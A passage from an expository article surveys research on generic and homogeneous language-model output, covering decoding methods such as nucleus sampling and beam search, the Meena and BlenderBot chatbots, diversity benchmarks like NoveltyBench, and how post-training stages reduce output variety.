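Negative distillation more than doubled distinct-2, though on film subtitles the score rose only from 0.71% to 1.02%. Human raters found its replies more informative than the likelihood model's in 77.3% of comparisons and less informative in 4.0%. They found its replies more relevant in 48.0% and less relevant in 17.3%, and most comparisons of fluency were ties. The human preference was larger than for MMI, though negative distillation raised distinct-2 on subtitles less than MMI-antiLM did.

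In these tests, the two older methods both scored below the plain model on distinct-1, and raters found negative distillation more fluent than negative training in 91.3% of comparisons. He and Glass had reported little or no loss of quality from negative training. Li, Feng and colleagues ran their competitors' methods themselves, and He and Glass describe how easily a wrong setting makes replies long or ungrammatical, so the poor results may be partly due to the settings.

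All these penalties would steer greedy search away from generic replies even if the original probabilities accurately reflected how people talk. The experiments therefore show that training can make replies less generic, but they don't establish why the models favored generic replies in the first place. A new objective doesn't necessarily add variety, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found when they rewarded quality alone.

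### Sampling as a test of the probabilities

A better way to check a model's probabilities is to sample text from it at random. If likelihood training had given bland text too much probability, the samples would be blander than human writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages under several decoding methods, and measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to each continuation.

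In the table, low perplexity means the text was highly probable under the model. Self-BLEU is the raw overlap here, so a higher figure means less variety. The repetition column gives the share of texts that ended in a loop.

| | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (beam of 16) | 1.5 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
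| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.1 | 0.32 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 12.4 corresponds to a typical word probability of 0.08, and one of 1.5 to about 0.67. People evidently don't write the most probable text, and searching for it produces loops and stock phrases. Holtzman and colleagues relate this to Grice's maxims, arguing that people avoid stating the obvious.

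The row for plain sampling tests the objective. If GPT-2's probabilities had matched what people write, sampled text and human text would have been about equally probable under the model. Instead, the samples were much less probable than human text, and slightly more varied as measured by Self-BLEU. GPT-2's error was therefore the opposite of blandness. It gave too much total probability to tens of thousands of unlikely words, and over a long passage some of these turn up and derail the text. One sample about stranded whales included an invented word, "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird.

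Nucleus sampling removes this tail. At each step it keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws a word from the set. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.04, followed by thousands of tiny ones, and p is 0.9, the method keeps the first three words and raises their probabilities to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Where many words are plausible, the set grows to hundreds. Top-k sampling, an older method, always keeps the same number of words, which can be too few in one place and too many in another.

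Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities and is higher when model text is harder to tell from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k sampling with 640 words 0.94 and plain sampling 0.67. The first two scores are approximate because HUSE fails when a method rules words out entirely, so the researchers mixed in the original probabilities with a weight of one tenth.

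Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why such cuts help. They proved that discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero chance of occurring in human text. That fits the view that the model's errors matter most among its least probable words.

The sampling results don't rule out likelihood training as part of the problem. Holtzman and colleagues also found that the more often GPT-2 has repeated a phrase, the higher the probability it assigns to another repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried. People seldom write in loops, so the model's probabilities seem to be wrong here, and greedy search gets stuck in these loops because it always picks the most probable word.

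They also doubt that larger models with the usual word-by-word training would solve the problem, because such models must "favor the lowest common denominator". Their own table supports the narrower conclusion that these models favor the common denominator when a system looks for the most probable text, since samples from a word-by-word model overlapped no more than human texts did.

Other researchers still blame training. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021), which proposes its own training method, argues that no decoding strategy repairs the underlying model, and reports that sampling fails to produce good text in directed tasks, where the input largely determines the output. Li and colleagues had dismissed sampling in 2015 for a related reason, preferring to find the right objective and optimise it exactly rather than add noise to an inadequate one. Sampling is a poor choice for translation,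 but open conversation leaves far more freedom in what to say. Holtzman and colleagues place goal-oriented dialogue, such as booking a table, somewhere between the two.

### Two large chatbots trained by likelihood

GPT-2 continued web pages rather than replying to people. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes the best test in conversation, Google's chatbot Meena. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its only training objective was to predict the next token, the same objective that led models to reply "I don't know" in 2015.

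Meena generated replies with sample-and-rank, which drew 20 complete replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the most probable one. This is a compromise between sampling and searching. In the earlier example, where "I don't know" has a probability of 5% and no other reply reaches 1%, plain sampling would return "I don't know" 5% of the time. Sample-and-rank with 20 draws would return it 64% of the time, because it would rank first whenever it was drawn at least once.

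Human judges labelled each reply for whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages. To show why both measures are necessary, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a much more capable model. None of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT.

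In free conversation, the basic version of Meena scored 72%. A fuller version with a filter and tuned decoding scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best other chatbot scored 56%. People were specific only 75% of the time, so even good speakers give some generic replies.

Adiwardana and colleagues also trained many versions of the model and used the same decoding method for all of them. The better a version predicted human replies, the higher its SSA, with an R² of 0.93. On a fixed set of conversations, the R² for specificity alone was 0.94. The versions that predicted human replies best therefore tended to be the most specific, the opposite of what we would expect if likelihood training pushed models towards generic replies. However, all the versions belong to one family, and Adiwardana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trend continues at lower perplexities.

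Their comparison with beam search uses only one question, "Why do you like the ocean?" The sampled replies mention snorkelling, a childhood in the desert and the smell of the sea. The ten beam-search replies are variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." The model assigned all ten a far higher probability than any of the sampled replies. The beam-search replies are repetitive and a little odd, but every one mentions the ocean, so they aren't generic in the sense of fitting any message.

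Meena's results don't isolate the effect of decoding, because its builders also cleaned the data. They removed any message that occurred more than 100 times, along with the whole branch of conversation below it. That would have removed the most common stock replies, much as Csaky and colleagues' filter does. Meena was also trained on 867 million examples, roughly 40 times as many as Li and colleagues' models, so it differs from them in scale as well as in data and decoding.

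Later in 2020, a second chatbot cast doubt on the idea that sampling was necessary. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) at Facebook trained models by likelihood on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on smaller collections of conversations that display personality, knowledge and empathy. They kept beam search but prevented it from ending a reply before a minimum number of tokens. Judges read pairs of conversations and said which speaker they would rather talk to at length. The table gives the share who preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter model with a minimum length to the same model without one.

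| Minimum length | Preferred to no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

All the results except the first are statistically significant. "I don't know." is about five tokens long, so a minimum of 20 rules it out unless the model adds to it. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which short replies had an advantage. Because distinct-n falls with length, it would also tend to count against a change that judges strongly preferred.

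Judges compared Roller and colleagues' best model with Google's published Meena conversations and found it more engaging by 75% to 25% and more human by 65% to 35%. Both chatbots were trained by likelihood, and the preferred one used beam search, although it also had the benefit of the extra conversational training. Roller and colleagues write that their models still kept to simple language and overused certain phrases. They tried to fix this with unlikelihood training, which penalised phrases that the model produced more often than people did, but the results were inconclusive.

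## Rich vocabulary and similar answers in present-day assistants

Present-day assistants seldom answer message after message with "I don't know". Asked for a metaphor or for advice, they usually write several fluent sentences on the subject, so their replies aren't generic in the sense of fitting almost any message. But people who ask an assistant the same thing tend to get much the same answer, and replies to different messages often follow the same plan. Distinct-n scores can miss both kinds of sameness, and in some comparisons assistants score higher than people on similar measures of variety.

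### Single essays and pooled text

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* compared essays by 240 people with 30 essays from each of four ChatGPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini). All answered the same question, whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Half of the people spoke English as their first language, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. The study measured lexical diversity as a moving average over 50-word windows, counting inflected forms of a word as the same word. People averaged 38.5 and ChatGPT 43.0. These figures only make sense as the number of different words per window, which gives ratios of 0.77 and 0.86.

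ChatGPT's essays were longer, but that has little effect on the scores because every window has the same length. Education and first language made almost no difference to the human scores, which ranged from 38.3 to 38.7 across eight groups. The newer versions of ChatGPT scored further from people than the older ones, with 41.3 for GPT-3.5 and 45.0 for o4-mini. The study used a single question, and it paid its writers a flat fee, so some of them may have hurried.

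The pooled counts in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* show the opposite pattern. The paper compares two collections of eight million words, one by people and one by various language models. It also compares two memoirs at about 31,000 words each, the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams* and a 2022 book that an editor assembled from ChatGPT's output. The table gives the share of n-grams that are distinct.

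| | People, 8 million words | Models, 8 million words | Henry Adams | ChatGPT memoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| Two-word sequences | 0.255 | 0.165 | 0.660 | 0.358 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.656 | 0.473 | 0.933 | 0.613 |
| Four-word sequences | 0.887 | 0.688 | 0.989 | 0.756 |

In the large collections, people used 2.7 times as many different words as the models. The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. Some of the gap may come from subject matter, because the human half was selected at random and may not cover the same topics as the model half. Human text also contains more misspellings, which count as new words, but even when the study excluded everything that occurred only once, the models relied more heavily on their most common phrases than people did.

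Both results can hold at once, because a moving average compares words only with nearby words, while a pooled count compares them across all the texts. Suppose a model writes ten 300-word essays, each with 180 different words drawn from the same list of 400. Ten people each write one essay of the same length with 130 different words, of which 80 appear in all ten essays and 50 are used by that writer alone. The ratio of different words to total words within an essay is 0.60 for the model and 0.43 for the people. When each set of ten essays is pooled, the model has 400 different words in 3,000, a ratio of 0.13, and the people have 580, a ratio of 0.19.

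Neither study computed both measures on the same texts, so this explanation is likely but unproven for assistants. Srivastava's GPT-2 models did show the pattern in a single body of text, where the ratio measured over 100-word windows rose while the total vocabulary shrank.

### A template for sympathy

Replies can also share a structure that word counts would not detect. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit posts in which people sought support. They broke down each reply using ten "tactics", such as validating the person's feelings, paraphrasing their post, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. Then they searched for a sequence of tactics that described as many of the model replies as possible.

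The template they found begins with an optional expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". The reply then paraphrases and validates what the user said, in any order, and sometimes adds encouragement. After that it gives advice and information, then alternates between reassurance and more advice, and may stop after any round.

In the first study, three models and paid writers with a background in psychology answered 101 posts, and people labelled the tactics. The second study tested the same template on 1,000 posts with newer models. Its human replies were the top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and a language model labelled the tactics.

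| Writer | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid writers, study 1 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users, study 2 | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The template is fairly loose, and four in ten paid writers followed it too. The human rate depends heavily on who is writing. Among the Reddit users, 68% shared an experience of their own, which the template has no place for, compared with 17% of the paid writers. The models in the first study never claimed such experiences, perhaps because their developers think it would be deceptive. The second study is the fairer test, since Gueorguieva and colleagues developed the template on the first study's data. In the second study, the match rates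 fell for all three model families but remained far above the human rate.

Single replies from people and models were about equally varied. In the first study, people used an average of 5.5 different tactics per reply and the models 5.1 to 5.5. The difference appears only in comparisons between replies, as with the pooled word counts. Pooled distinct-n would probably not show it, though, because a model that paraphrases each post takes new words from each one.

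In the first study, independent raters found the models' templated replies more empathetic than the human replies, giving them average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71. Someone who asks for support once sees only one reply, so they may not notice the template, just as they may not notice that a single "I don't know" is a generic reply.

### The other "distinct" score

NoveltyBench is a test of whether a model can give several different answers to the same request. Its main score is also called "distinct", but it counts answers instead of n-grams. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected 1,100 prompts that people would answer in different ways, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". They sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and sorted them into groups of equivalent answers. The score is the number of groups:

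$$\text{distinct}_k = \text{number of groups among } k \text{ answers}$$

Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names belong to the same group. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, because overlap and embedding scores disagreed with human judgements of equivalence. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human label 79% of the time, so individual scores contain a good deal of error.

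A model might answer the same request ten times, naming Nairobi in nine differently worded sentences and Cairo in the tenth. Its distinct-n could be high, but its NoveltyBench score would be 2. Distinct-n computed across replies to different messages could also be high for a system that gives one fixed, specific answer to each request, although that system would get the lowest possible NoveltyBench score of 1.

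Of the 20 models tested on NoveltyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten, GPT-4o 2.88 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.20. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest average, 6.74. NoveltyBench also gives a utility score, which accounts for the quality of each answer and gives no credit for repeats. Llama 3.2 1B's utility score was 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27, so many of its different answers must have been poor. Noisy output can therefore raise a count of different answers as well as a count of different words.

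Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. Because all eight worked or studied at the same institution, the researchers expected answers from a wider group to vary even more.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, report the score as the number of groups divided by the number of answers. They sampled 15 answers per prompt from four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models scored 26% to 38% when they reasoned in English. When they reasoned in one of 14 other languages and then answered in English, the averages were 31% to 46%, with little loss of quality.

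Shares based on different numbers of answers aren't comparable, for much the same reason that distinct-n scores from texts of different lengths aren't. Qwen3-8B's 15 answers fell into about 4.3 groups (28.6%) and GPT-4o's ten answers into 2.88 groups (28.8%), so the shares are almost equal even though Qwen3-8B gave more different answers in its larger sample.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that language models give similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations into a dataset called Infinity-Chat. For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 replies from each of 25 models and measured similarity as the cosine between the replies' embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

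When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

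Replies to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues give as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the distinction matters because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and tone, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ.

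Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped replies by idea. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase variety. Some extra similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

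The critique also examined the river example without using embeddings. A language model labelled what time was compared to in each of 750 new metaphors from 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, with some replies offering several comparisons. In replies from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The replies therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters, but they were no less repetitive. Time was also an unusually favourable example because, of twelve topics, it produced the most similar replies within each model.

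People might choose the river too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but left out the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) provides a human baseline for other tasks: thinking of unusual uses for objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Yang and colleagues measured the share of human responses that had a model response close by in an embedding space. They compared this with the share of the same responses that a second, equally large human sample covered.

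| | Unusual uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Second human sample | 89% | 89% | 89% |

On average, 94% to 98% of the models' responses fell within the range of the human responses, compared with 90% to 93% of the second human sample. The models' responses clustered near the centre of that range and covered its edges worst. Comparing a single model with many people is a demanding test, but even the pooled responses of all five models didn't reach human coverage. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the larger ones.

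Whether models resemble one another depends heavily on which aspect of the text one measures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared replies from 18 models to 279 open-ended requests on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where D_intra is the average distance between two replies by the same model to the same request, D_inter is the distance between replies by different models, and D_random is the distance between random replies from the whole collection. N is 1 if a different model's reply is as close as another reply from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random reply.

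| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole replies | 0.91 |
| Matching of individual sentences by meaning | 0.81 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Vocabulary richness (MTLD) | 0.33 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

The models therefore say similar things in different words, and each has its own habits for beginning and ending a reply. A low N for openings means that models differ from one another. Each model's own openings vary little, with a distance of 0.07 within a model compared with 0.32 between models.

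Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Replies by the same model became significantly closer to one another on 17 measures and further apart on 5. Different models moved significantly further apart on 14 measures and closer together on 7. Whole-reply embeddings misleadingly showed the models becoming 10% closer to one another, whereas a finer comparison of individual sentences showed them moving 9.6% further apart. The sentence comparison also matched human judgement better. On 90 pairs of replies, its correlation with people's ratings of similarity in meaning was 0.61, against 0.42 for whole-reply embeddings. Model sizes varied between years, so these trends have no single clear cause.

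### Likelihood training and later training

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text by likelihood training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on a smaller set of example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that judges preferred, and reinforcement learning often comes last.

There is a theoretical reason to suspect the last two stages. Likelihood training favours probabilities that match the data, variety included. Training on a reward R(r) for each reply r pushes up

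$$\sum_r p(r)\,R(r),$$

which is highest when the model always gives the reply with the highest reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best probability for a reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally probable and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. With β at 0.1, the first ends up with 88% of the probability, although judges liked the second nearly as much.

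Pretraining may also narrow the output. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found this narrowing in three families of models whose training text is public. They gave the models the first three to five tokens of passages from that text, had them write the next two to four, and compared the results with the real continuations. The table gives distinct-2 for 20,000 samples.

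| | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Greedy search | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.284 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| Plain sampling | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.570 |

Every model also had a lower distinct-3 score than the training data under every decoding method. Sampling from a model that had learned its training data perfectly should give about the same score as the data, so the shortfall under plain sampling suggests that the models' probabilities are too concentrated. This shortfall is about a third of the one under greedy search, and the choice of decoding method accounts for the rest of the greedy search shortfall.

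Holtzman and colleagues' plain samples from GPT-2 were slightly too varied instead, but their passages were much longer. On Wu and Farnia's preferred entropy measure, the gap shrank when the models had more of the passage as context. For OLMo's 16-token continuations, it averaged 35 after an 8-token opening and 12 after a 32-token opening. Requests to assistants usually give more than three to five tokens of context, so the distinct-2 gaps may overstate the effect in assistants.

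*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* examined the later stages directly, using OLMo 3, whose developers released copies of the 7-billion-parameter model from every stage of training. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The study drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured their average distance in meaning with Sentence-BERT embeddings. The table gives changes as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

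| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, a form of likelihood training, caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that had it. The study attributes the loss to the data, because examples written by two models contain less variety than the web. On this account, likelihood training accurately reproduced a narrow set of answers. The Instruct version supports this explanation, since its broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost, even though its training started from that model.

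Preference training removed 23% of the variety in the Instruct version but only 4% in the Think version, which had less left to lose. These figures don't isolate the effect of human preferences, because a GPT model judged some of the pairs. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, possibly because its rewards were mostly for correct answers and for following instructions. Such a reward is the same for every correct solution, so the model has little reason to settle on one. By contrast, a reward for general quality had made the answers of Li, Zhang and colleagues' smaller Llama model less varied.

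Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Counting only correct answers left 38% of the loss on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. On story prompts, a language model judged the trained models' stories better than the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

The same stories show that a word count can be misleading. From the pretrained model to the final Think model, the distance in meaning between stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while expectation-adjusted distinct rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The size of that rise is hard to interpret because of how the paper adjusts for longer sequences, but the two scores clearly moved in opposite directions.

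Qiu and colleagues found that preference training also makes different models' replies more similar. They compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, another model whose developers published its training stages. The embedding distance between the two models' replies was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The replies' openings, closings and use of headings became less alike over the same stages.

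*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that developers can't restore variety through changes made at the time of use alone, because the Think models' answers stayed just as similar when the researchers made them skip their written reasoning. That rules out one remedy, but others had some effect. Xu and Zhang got more varied answers by changing the language of the reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for avoiding clichés. Among replies that their labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance.
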